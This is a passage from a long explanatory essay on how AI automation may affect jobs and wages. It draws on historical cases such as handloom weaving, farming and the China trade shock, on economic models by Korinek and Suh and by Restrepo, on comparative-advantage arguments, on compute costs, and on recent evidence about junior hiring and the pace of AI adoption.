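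Economic historians now play down the size of the pause, according to Mint. One reason is that estimates depend on which wages and prices they use. Gregory Clark's figures, based on building workers, show larger gains than the series Allen relied on. Another reason is that Nicholas Crafts found the labour share changed little during the industrial revolution. Employers paid workers in line with the value of what they produced, but the things workers bought, especially food and housing, became more expensive relative to the things they made. Crafts also thinks productivity growth was modest, so there was less to share than people suppose.

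This weakens the case that machines moved income from workers to owners, but it matters less for the question of how workers lived. A mill hand whose wage kept pace with the price of yarn was no better off if his rent rose faster. Both accounts also describe averages, which combine the rising pay of engine builders with the collapsing pay of weavers. Even if the pause were very small, the weavers' losses would be just as large.

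### The displaced and their successors

The next generation usually found work, but many displaced workers never recovered. Young people choose a trade after the machine has arrived, and they have no seniority to lose. Someone who has spent twenty years at a loom or a switchboard has skills that have lost most of their value, and has less time left to earn back the cost of retraining. The claim that "people adapted" can therefore be true of a country even if most of its displaced workers never did. For partial automation by AI, it matters whether that claim describes new workers or displaced ones. New workers may struggle this time too, since Mint reports a shortage of openings for graduates, particularly programmers.

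Even the newcomers' success depended on each machine doing only a narrow job. A dial exchange could connect local calls but could not take dictation or serve lunch. For years it could not handle long-distance calls either, so the telephone company kept some of its experienced operators for those. Machines can also take over the work that absorbed labour earlier, as happened in weaving. Hand weaving absorbed labour for roughly a generation after spinning was mechanised, until inventors built a working power loom.

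In 2022, Tyson and Zysman still expected AI to stay narrow over the coming decade. They thought people would keep an advantage in dealing with other people, in physical work in unpredictable places such as building sites, and in general problem-solving. The advantage in problem-solving looks much less secure now that AI agents complete many research tasks that take a person several hours. The history of narrow machines does not show whether AI would also take new tasks as fast as people thought of them.

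The history is still useful for partial automation, provided that people don't judge it by total employment, as Mint does. High employment is good evidence that economies have kept creating jobs, but little evidence of whether displaced workers did well. Young women's employment held steady in towns that switched to dial telephones, while older operators stopped working or took worse jobs. A Pennsylvanian who lost a quarter of his income still counted as employed once he found another job. There were more handloom weavers in 1825 than in 1806, but a weaver whose pay had fallen from 33 shillings a week to a few still counted as one worker.

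## What work remains if machines can do every task

People who claim that AI leaves displaced workers no sector to move into expect one general system to learn each new job as readily as the last, which the narrow machines of the past could not do. An AI system that answers customers' calls can also write letters, keep accounts and search case law, so a call-centre worker who retrains as a bookkeeper may have to compete with the same system again.

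*No Fourth Sector*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the popular version of the claim. Workers moved from farms to factories and then to services, and now that machines are entering services, there is no fourth sector to move to. The post adds that older machines took over single tasks or fixed sequences of tasks, whereas AI takes over whole skills, such as using language, so all the jobs a person could do with that skill start to disappear together.

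One commenter pointed out that manufacturing became large only as farm workers arrived, and that some small industry today might grow the same way. Another noted that losing a whole skill is nothing new, since a farmer who lost his work to a tractor did not find a different job that required ploughing. A lorry driver could also still take a job in a supermarket, where full automation might be decades away. These are good objections to counting sectors. The author responded with a narrower claim, that there is no large category of work that buyers want more of, that unskilled people can do, and that machines will not soon take over. This claim doesn't depend on how economists label industries, but history cannot confirm it because it is a forecast about machines.

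Newly invented kinds of work might still employ displaced people, as they have since 1940. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that this would happen with a general AI system, because they think new jobs mostly recombine old elements. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, was new, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. A machine that could do each element could in principle do any new combination of them. Under partial automation, somebody still has to discover which combinations are worth doing, and people may keep that role for some time. If machines can do every task, they can do this one too, so the claim that new work offers people no refuge is true almost by definition.

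No law of economics requires technology to create jobs. Korinek makes this point in a talk summarised in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describing job creation as a regularity that held while human labour was the scarce resource.

People can still have work even if machines can do every task. A machine that can do a job may be more valuable doing something else, so an employer may hire a person for that job. Economists' models predict quite different wages for that person, depending on what they assume is scarce.

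### The race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh rank the basic tasks of an economy by complexity, measured by the computation a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a frontier that rises as computing improves. The tasks also complement one another, just as a restaurant with ten times as many ovens needs more waiters to serve ten times as many diners.

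Each advance of the frontier has a productivity effect, which raises wages, and a displacement effect, which lowers them as the same number of workers crowd into fewer tasks. The balance depends on how much capital there is, meaning machines, data centres, factories and so on. Let s be the share of tasks that machines can do, and let K and L be the amounts of capital and labour, measured so that a unit of either does equal work on a task open to both. Labour earns more than capital as long as

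K / L > s / (1 − s).

When machines can do half the tasks, there must be more capital than labour for machines to cover all of those tasks. At 90% there must be more than nine times as much capital as labour, at 99% more than 99 times, and at 100% no amount is enough. Without enough capital, some people work on the same tasks as machines, and an hour of human work earns only what the equivalent machine earns.

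In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They start to fall at about 83%, and by 91% they have lost about 85% of their value. Output is then eleven times what it would be with no automation, but wages are the same as they would be without it. In this example, rising wages would give little warning of the collapse.

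Automation makes investment more profitable, so owners build more machines, and the extra machines raise the value of the work people still do. Whether this keeps wages up as automation advances depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. The brain's finite computing power suggests that there is. If so, machines will eventually reach that limit and wages will collapse, however much people save and invest.

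If human work has no such limit, there are always a few tasks that only people can do, and wages depend on how fast the share of those tasks shrinks. With the values Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, wages keep growing in the long run as long as that share shrinks by less than 18% a year, and they grow fastest when it shrinks by 9%. Above 18%, automation outpaces investment. In the business-as-usual scenario, the share shrinks by 1% a year and output grows by about 2%, much as it has in rich countries over the past century.

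In the simulations, if machines take 20 years to reach every task, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If they take five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse there too, but begin to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up. A collapse in wages would therefore not prove that human work was finished.

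In those simulations, all workers have the same skills. When Korinek and Suh let skills differ, a shrinking number of workers with abilities above the frontier earn more and more, while everyone else's wage equals the cost of using a machine instead.

### Comparative advantage and the price of a machine-hour

A person or machine has a comparative advantage in a task when doing it displaces less other work than it would for someone or something else, even if the other does every task better. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The machine is better at both tasks, but each meal it cooks takes the time it needs to write five reports, while each meal a person cooks takes the time they need to write half a report. People therefore have the comparative advantage in cooking, and it would be wasteful for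 them to sit idle.

If buyers want more meals than human cooks can make, machines cook the rest, and the price of cooking a meal settles at the cost of having a machine do it. A machine cooks twenty meals an hour, so that price is a twentieth of its hourly rent. A person cooks two meals an hour, so an hour of their work is worth a tenth of that rent.

| Rent for a machine-hour | Price of cooking one meal | Value of a human hour |
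|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50 | $100 |
| $50 | $2.50 | $5 |
| $5 | $0.25 | $0.50 |

The cook has a job in all three cases and does it equally well, but for an eight-hour day she earns $800, $40 or $4. If her room, food and heating cost $60 a day, she lives well in the first case and cannot live on her wage in the other two.

An hour of a human cook's work is worth at most a tenth of a machine-hour. If human cooks can make all the meals anyone wants, competition among them lowers the price further. At worst, cooking pays no better than writing reports, and a human hour is worth a hundredth of a machine-hour.

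Low wages would matter less if everything the cook bought became cheaper too. An hour of her work buys ten reports in each case, while she could write only one herself, so cheap machines would not hurt her if machine time were the only cost of anything. They hurt her because her wage buys less of the things that extra machine time cannot easily produce, above all land. Energy and ingredients may also be scarce until people build more power stations and farms.

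*Why I'm worried about job loss* raises the same objection to arguments from comparative advantage in general. The principle implies that human labour keeps some value, but it does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

### Wages tied to the cost of compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) extends the task model he developed with Acemoglu to a world in which machines can do every task given enough computing power, which he assumes grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which does not have to. Producing food and energy, running logistics and doing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and customer support may be supplementary.

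He concludes that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, and that comparative advantage does not reserve any of it for people. If only people did some essential tasks, machine work on the other tasks would grow with compute while human work stayed the same, and the shortage of human work would hold back everything else. Using machines on those tasks too would end the shortage, so it becomes worthwhile.

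In the long run, a worker with a given skill then earns

wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to replace the worker,

where the second term refers to the task on which the worker is hardest to replace. In the cooking example, the rent for a machine-hour is the value of compute, and a tenth of a machine-hour is what it takes to replace the cook. People who do supplementary work that machines have left alone earn less than this formula gives, because if they cost more, machines would do their work too.

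Wages depend on the cost of replacing a person, so they stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo uses estimates of the human brain's capacity that range from 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, which gives eight billion brains a total of roughly 10^26 to 10^28. He puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10^21. If it reached 10^30, human work would be worth at most about 1% of total income, and he cites an estimate that 10^54 is possible in the long run.

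Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up poorer. If their total wages fell below what they had earned before, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce things the old way and earn the old wages. An efficient economy must therefore pay them at least that much.

This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the old economy in his proof has no compute. In *Discussion*, a published comment on his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that it is unclear whether workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Today's wages are high partly because machines already do so much while people remain essential, and full automation would remove that premium. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage likewise falls back to what it would be without machines, which would be a catastrophe for most people alive now.

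The zone would also need land, minerals and energy, and would have to compete with the AI economy to buy them. Restrepo admits that the argument then no longer holds for wages. He replies that wages and income from land combined would still rise, and that people own land just as they own their labour. Some people do own land, but those who own none would get the lower wage without the higher income from land.

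How wages get to this point depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, firms automate tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout, though a particular worker's pay may dip. If compute is plentiful and the obstacle is knowing how to automate a task, firms automate it as soon as they know how, and pay can change suddenly. The largest drop comes when machines become able to do the last task that uses a worker's skill, because the worker has no other task to move to.

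### Could scarce compute keep wages high?

The best-known case for optimism is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. But AI needs compute, which is always limited, and people do not. Suppose a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour of medical work or $2,000 in an hour of electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 an hour. Having the AI do engineering while the doctor sees patients produces $2,200 an hour, compared with $1,000 if the AI sees patients and the doctor sits idle.

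Smith thinks that if AI made a society very rich, people would pay a great deal for work done by humans, perhaps $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. He also says that comparative advantage would still matter however much compute there was, because a richer society would want more AI, which would raise the value of its best uses without limit.

Smith's arithmetic depends on the $2,000 staying high. As firms put more compute into engineering, they take the most valuable projects first, and the next unit of compute may add only $700. The AI engineer and the human doctor then produce $900 together, while an AI doctor alone produces $1,000, so the AI takes the appointment. Smith would reply that new uses for AI keep appearing. In Restrepo's model, however, when compute is the limiting factor, the value of a unit of compute falls as compute accumulates and settles at a fixed level. Smith's doctor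 could not charge $2,000 for long, because a machine would be cheaper at that price. Smith's version requires demand for AI to outgrow supply indefinitely, which is possible but is an extra assumption that does not follow from comparative advantage.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects more broadly that comparative advantage is a model with simplifying assumptions, and that strong AI takes the economy too far from the conditions the model was made for.

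Smith discusses horses, a common counterexample to his argument. Their comparative advantage in pulling things did not save them when motor vehicles arrived. He explains that horses needed urban land for stables and people's time for their care, both of which had become more valuable in other uses. People and AI also compete for energy and land, so comparative advantage protects people only if AI is limited by something people do not need, such as chips. In his 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith stresses that he had called well-paid work possible rather than certain, and he proposes legal limits on how much land and energy data centres may use.

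Korinek and Suh also model an economy with a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income. In their business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarcer than capital after about 25, even though people never run out of tasks. Machines that speed up research could raise wages again by making everything more productive. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely, but they have no model that combines them.

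In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that a technology able to replace workers in all tasks may break the reassuring pattern of the past two centuries. In the cooking example, wages would fall below subsistence, the bare minimum needed to stay alive, if machine-hours became cheap while food and shelter did not. Barnett does not think people would starve as a result. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that most people would live far better on other income, such as returns on investments, though this requires them to have such income.

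Compute is scarce now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models. An agent that never stops works about four times as many hours a week as a full-time employee, so even the upper figure is equivalent to fewer than 700 million workers, compared with about 3.5 billion worldwide. The chips could run billions of agents with smaller, more efficient models.

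The trend in prices is a bigger problem for Smith's argument. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a job that AI can already do for $100 in compute would cost less than $8 in a year, and a person couldn't charge much more than that to do it. These tests have answers that are easy to check, and the cost of messier work may be falling more slowly.

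Thompson and colleagues give reasons to expect a slowdown. Processor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013, and chip features are now approaching the size of atoms. Better algorithms have made up for much of this. From 2014 to 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, but algorithms cannot improve forever either. A slowdown would leave people with more work for longer, but the work would not be well paid in the end unless compute stopped growing altogether or some work stayed out of its reach.

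### Work that people want other people to do

Some work may remain for people because buyers want a person to do it. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet chess is now more popular than ever, because spectators want to see what a human mind can do. Thompson and colleagues similarly argue that audiences pay partly to see athletes struggle. The same is probably true of hand-made furniture and live music, where buyers value the human effort.

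If enough people feel this way, it could support a lot of employment. If people spent 10% of all income on services that only a human can provide, workers would receive 10% of what the economy produces, however much the machines make. If output grew tenfold, that 10% would equal all of today's output, so workers would earn more in total than they do now, when they receive about 60%. Thompson and colleagues note that people also spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they grow richer. All of these have at least some human element.

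Restrepo is sceptical that people will insist on human workers. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He thinks few people would insist on a human therapist instead, and even fewer would keep a sick child away from a better machine doctor. People already accept automated checkouts, tax software and automated investment advice in place of friendly human service, which many presumably liked but not enough to pay for.

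So it matters what the buyer is paying for. A patient who wants the right diagnosis will take it from whichever doctor or machine is most often right. But a dying person may want someone who can feel for her, and a machine that only recognises her distress may not satisfy her, however well it responds. Care for the dying, professional friendship and perhaps the teaching of difficult children therefore seem safer from replacement than most of medicine and law. Tastes can change, though, and some people may come to prefer machine-made art or an AI confidant that won't repeat their secrets.

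The number of jobs is also uncertain. In chess and sport, a few stars earn a lot and most other players earn nothing. Hospitality and care employ millions, but at low wages, and their customers need money to pay for them. If most income went to a few owners of compute, workers who sold human company would depend on how much human company those owners wanted.

People also think a human ought to do some jobs, whatever they would prefer as customers. Many would object to a machine sentencing a prisoner or deciding to fire a weapon. Some may object because they believe human judges make fewer mistakes or explain themselves better, but that reason would no longer hold once machines did both better. Others may believe that only a person can be answerable to another person for such a decision, however good machines become. Korinek and Suh suspect that even these jobs would come under pressure, because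 it may become hard to defend keeping error-prone human judges when machines are demonstrably fairer.

Judges, legislators and clergy are well under 1% of workers in a country like the United States, so moral objections would have to cover many more jobs to support wages in general. A government could keep machines out of more jobs by law. Korinek and Suh calculate that if it slowed automation just enough to make wages grow as fast as possible, wages would grow indefinitely instead of collapsing. Output would be only slightly lower at first, but eventually the country would give up almost everything that full automation would have produced. Voters might accept that, but firms and neighbouring states would have strong reasons to break the rule.

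### Physical work and robots

Most forecasts of full automation start with work done at a computer, so manual and care work are the obvious jobs for displaced workers to turn to. Comments on *No Fourth Sector* suggested that mechanics, plumbers and fruit pickers would keep their jobs longer than programmers. This fits Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that walking over rough ground or picking up a cup feels effortless to people but takes a machine far more computation than arithmetic or logic does.

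Restrepo's model already allows some tasks to need much more compute than others. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, also assumes that machines can never do some essential physical tasks, or that compute stops growing before they can. People then permanently keep a share of income. If the economy always spends half its income on physical work and only people can do that work, the labour share settles at a half.

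He also gives a numerical example in which physical work can be automated but takes a great deal of compute. Machines have enough compute for all mental work after 11.5 years and for all physical work after 92. The example assumes that compute grows by only about 22% a year, and it seems to contain a unit error. Bara puts the world's AI capacity at 10^22 operations per second but then uses the same number as operations per year, which makes the starting capacity some 30 million times too small. His economy also has only half a million workers, which partly offsets the error. With the units corrected and 3.5 billion workers, the 92 years become about 50, or about 14 if compute doubled every year. The corrected figures also imply that the world already has enough compute for all mental work, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate for the most advanced agents. So the dates deserve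 little weight. The example is useful for showing that wages from physical work last only if the obstacle to automating it is permanent, and that a large compute requirement delays their fall.

Robots in 2026 do best where people can map or control their surroundings. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, and warehouse robots carry shelves and parcels along marked routes. Private homes and care homes are much harder. In one hour a carer may lift a man out of bed, wash him, notice that he is more confused than yesterday and calm him down. Hoists help with lifting, sensors detect falls, and a robotic seal called Paro has comforted people with dementia since the 2000s, but a person still does the washing and dressing. Companies have filmed humanoid robots folding laundry, but the films don't show how often the robots fail or what an hour of their work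 costs.

How soon machines could take over physical work depends partly on whether the obstacle is software or machinery. *No Fourth Sector* argued that people had been able to steer vehicles by radio for over a century and lacked only the software to replace the driver. Driverless taxis largely support this, and if the same is true of robots that work with their hands, progress in AI could make them capable quickly. Even then, someone would have to build and pay for hundreds of millions of them. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, such as visually inspecting goods. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades in many cases, even if the cost of the systems halved every year. If costs fell 13-fold a year, that period would be considerably shorter, but cameras, installation and repairs do not get cheaper as fast as computation does.

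If AI automates only some work, manual and care work could take in displaced workers, possibly for a long time. Pay would depend on how many people moved into it. One commenter on *No Fourth Sector* imagined half the population retraining to cut hair and ruining the trade for existing barbers. Much the same happened in handloom weaving. Office workers could learn basic care work in weeks or months, though ageing populations in many countries will need more of it, which would absorb some of the newcomers. Electricians and plumbers train for years, so their wages would probably hold up longer.

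## How fast AI spreads compared with how fast people change jobs

Displaced workers need both new jobs and time to move into them. Care homes might hire 100,000 former office workers over ten years, but they could not train and hire that many in a single year. The pace of automation therefore matters as well as how much of people's work machines eventually do. Farming in rich countries has gradually lost nearly all its workers, mostly without mass unemployment. American manufacturing lost only about a third of its jobs between 2000 and 2010, but many of the towns that depended on them had still not recovered a decade later.

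### The slow decline of farming

Historians' estimates and official statistics give roughly these shares of workers in farming:

| Year | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 22% | 55% |
| 1900 | 9% | 40% |
| 1950 | 5% | 12% |
| 2000 | under 2% | about 2% |

In a May 2026 article, which Infobae republished in Spanish, The Economist points out that the share of English workers in farming had been falling since the sixteenth century without collapsing. American companies were selling tractors by the early twentieth century, but farm work in the United States still took generations to shrink.

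The fall in farming's share of the workforce overstates how many people had to leave farming. Between 1900 and 1930 that share fell from about 40% to about 22% in the United States, but the whole workforce grew from about 29 million to 49 million. The number of farm workers therefore fell only from nearly 12 million to just under 11 million. A farmer who was forty in 1900 could usually keep farming for the rest of his working life, while some of his children took jobs in town.

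### How much retirement can absorb

Imagine an occupation of 100 people who each work for 40 years, with their ages evenly spread. Every year 2.5 of them retire. If machines halve the occupation and employers hire nobody new, the number of people who lose their jobs in mid-career depends on how long the halving takes:

| Time taken to halve | Retire | Lose their job in mid-career | Share of those not yet retired who lose their job |
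|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12.5 | 37.5 | 43% |
| 10 years | 25 | 25 | 33% |
| 20 years | 50 | 0 | 0% |

In general, if machines remove a share c of the jobs over T years, the share of workers displaced in mid-career is

c − T / 40,

or zero if retirement covers the whole cut. Such an occupation can lose 2.5% of its original size each year without forcing anyone out.

Occupations differ in how quickly they can shrink without layoffs. Programmers are younger than average, so a smaller share of them retires each year. Call-centre staff often leave within a few years, so an employer can shrink a call centre quickly without dismissing anyone, as long as those who leave have other jobs to go to.

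Losing jobs through retirement can still harm young people. In the twenty-year case, 50 young people who would have entered the occupation have to do something else. The farm workers' children could enter another trade, but if machines could do every task, young people would have no other trade to enter, and a slow pace would protect only their parents.

American farm employment halved between 1950 and 1970, from about 7 million to about 3.5 million. Retirement alone could have accounted for that only if no young people had taken up farming. Some did, so many adults must have left in mid-career. They included Black sharecroppers in the South, whom landowners no longer needed after buying mechanical cotton pickers. Many of these sharecroppers moved to northern cities where factories were beginning to cut jobs.

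### The China trade shock

American manufacturing is a faster case. China's exports grew very quickly after 1990, especially after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. American manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in 2010. These imports, automation and the 2008 recession all contributed. By the arithmetic above, retirement could have absorbed about three-quarters of that decline. But the factories that competed with Chinese goods were concentrated in places that made furniture, clothes, shoes or toys, and those places lost jobs far faster than the national average.

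In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets in the United States by how much their industries competed with Chinese imports. To separate the effect of the imports from other problems in the American economy, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Wages fell too, mainly outside manufacturing, where more people were competing for the same jobs.

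Government payments replaced little of the lost earnings. For the same $1,000 of imports, annual household earnings fell by about $550 per adult, while transfers rose by about $58 per person. Most of the increase went to medical, disability and retirement benefits. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose jobs to imports, accounted for less than a dollar of it.

In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), the same three economists found that the places that had faced more import growth still had lower employment rates and lower incomes per person in 2019, although that growth had levelled off around 2010. Few of their residents had moved away, apart from immigrants and people aged 25 to 39. In *Places versus People* (2025), the three economists and two more colleagues followed individual workers. The number of jobs in the affected places eventually recovered,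 mostly because people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived took jobs in shops, hospitals and schools. The former factory workers mostly did not share in the recovery.

These comparisons measure how much worse the exposed places did than others, so they leave out what everyone gained from cheaper goods. They are still the best evidence of what happens to a place that loses jobs faster than its workers retire. AI's effects may be less local, since offices tend to be in large cities with many kinds of employer, and graduates move more readily than factory workers did. But a displaced accountant might find that accountants in the next city are losing their jobs in the same year.

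### How quickly firms are taking up AI

The best regular measure of business use of AI in the United States is a Census Bureau survey that asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in any part of the business. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share of firms answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The share is higher among large firms, with a six-survey average of 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

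Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so older figures are lower and not comparable with later ones. In October 2026 it changed the wording again because of an executive order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence", explaining that this used to be called AI. The first two readings under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change does not seem to have confused many firms.

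The share of firms using AI grew by a factor of about 1.4 in under eleven months. On METR's benchmark, the length of task that AI can finish has recently doubled every four months. At that rate, it would have grown about sixfold over the same period. The two units are not comparable, but AI's ability is clearly growing much faster than its use.

Firms that use AI also tend to use it in limited ways. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, draws on a more detailed survey from the winter of 2025 to 2026, when 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI. More than half of these firms used it in three or fewer parts of the business, most commonly sales and marketing, and two-thirds used it only to help with tasks. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI, though firms that used it in more parts of the business, or invested more in it, were more likely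 to have done so.

Suppose that clerks are spread evenly across firms, that the share of firms using AI rises by 8 percentage points a year, and that each new user cuts its clerks by 30%. Then 2.4% of clerks' jobs disappear each year, just under what retirement can absorb. If each new user cuts its clerks by 60%, 4.8% disappear each year, and about half of that loss falls on people in mid-career. The effect on clerks therefore depends on how much work AI replaces at each firm as well as on how many firms use it. So far, the amount of work replaced at each firm seems to be small.

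### Young workers

The easiest way for employers to reduce staff gradually is to stop hiring, so the first signs should appear among people looking for their first job. The most cited evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used monthly records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers at a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could help with or do, and compared employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

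Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing them more often, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than work alongside it.

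European studies find a similar pattern among young workers. ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) finds no broad job losses from AI in Germany, but says people starting their careers feel the effects first. ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026) reports the institute's finding that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations fell from about 279,000 in mid-2022 to 239,000 in early 2026, while total employment in those occupations rose slightly. Bertheau's *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?* (2026), which describes a study Bertheau worked on, reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 in France have fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed jobs since late 2022 and by 7.5% in the least exposed.

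The evidence that something has changed is much stronger than the evidence that AI caused it. Exposed occupations were already diverging from others before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for other differences between occupations. Without these adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees reduced the gap to 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

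The adjustment for degrees is hard to interpret. If young graduates are struggling for other reasons, it removes an effect wrongly attributed to AI. But language models are good at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of the real effect.

Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They argue that working from home makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer people who already know the job. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. Analysed separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a fall of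 about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When Lambert and Schindler put both into the same analysis, the effect of AI mostly disappeared while the effect of remote work remained.

The timing supports them, at least for the start of the decline. The junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z’s Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026) reports that New York Fed economists similarly link as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic to jobs that people can do remotely.

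Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, and the 18-point gap narrowed only to 15 points. Brynjolfsson's study counts employed people in their early twenties, while Lambert and Schindler's measures the junior share of new hires and uses data that stop in 2025. The gap in the payroll records kept widening until at least mid-2026. Working from home had levelled off well before then, so it explains the recent widening less easily than the original fall, though firms may have taken years to adjust their hiring to it.

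Some studies find no special effect on the young. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports on a study by Eurofound, an agency of the European Union, that covered all 27 member countries between 2011 and 2025. The hiring rate of young people fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, but the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell slightly more in proportion, from 10.2% to 8.9%. Newly hired young people were also increasingly likely to enter occupations that use AI heavily. These averages could still hide an effect on the young in a few countries or occupations. *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (Ketheeswaran, 2026) describes such an effect in Germany, negative for younger workers and growing, but still small.

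In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, when a new class left university and AI was more widely used at work than ever before. They compared that summer with earlier ones, and recent graduates with older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not recently looked for one.

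Fairlie and Wu's survey is consistent with the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and became a waiter counts as employed in the survey but not as a programmer in the ADP records. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 in those records fell by only about 2%. So far young people seem mostly to be finding other jobs, as young women did when their towns switched to dial telephones. The payroll study does not follow individuals closely enough to show whether those jobs are as good.

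### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will affect the economy over decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, building products, individuals adopting those products, and organisations changing how they work to benefit from them. Better models directly speed up only the first stage. The last stage is slower and depends on managers, regulators and customers, who learn slowly and have good reasons to be careful where mistakes are dangerous.

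Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for the spread of AI is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and saved little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, some forty years after the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against mistaking wide use for heavy use. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

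The Economist covers a longer period. According to the economist Robert Gordon, output per person in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than 2.5% a year for a sustained period since 1300, and this slow growth has meant that old jobs disappeared slowly. In 1830, half a century after James Watt improved the steam engine, all the steam engines in Britain produced about 160,000 horsepower, as much as a thousand modern cars. In the mid-twentieth century, workers moved between industries and occupations at more than twice today's rate, and people remember the period for its rising wages.

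Gordon's ceiling applies only to the leading economy, though. Countries that adopted existing technology have changed much faster. South Korea had about 60% of its workers in farming in the early 1960s and under 20% by 1990, a change that took the United States more than sixty years. So the ceiling may mostly limit how fast people invent things, and any firm with an internet connection can use an AI system that already exists. However, South Korea's farmers were moving to factories that were hiring, and AI may not leave displaced workers with similar jobs to move to.

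People who expect AI to spread quickly reply that it can help install itself. Agents can write the software that connects them to a firm's records, or operate the programs its staff already use, so the firm does not need the equivalent of a new building. Workers can also start without waiting for their employers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025, while only about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of the year. The Forked Lightning newsletter argues that remote work broke junior office jobs into routine tasks that a machine can read. If so, remote work and AI are partly one explanation, because remote work made AI easier to use.

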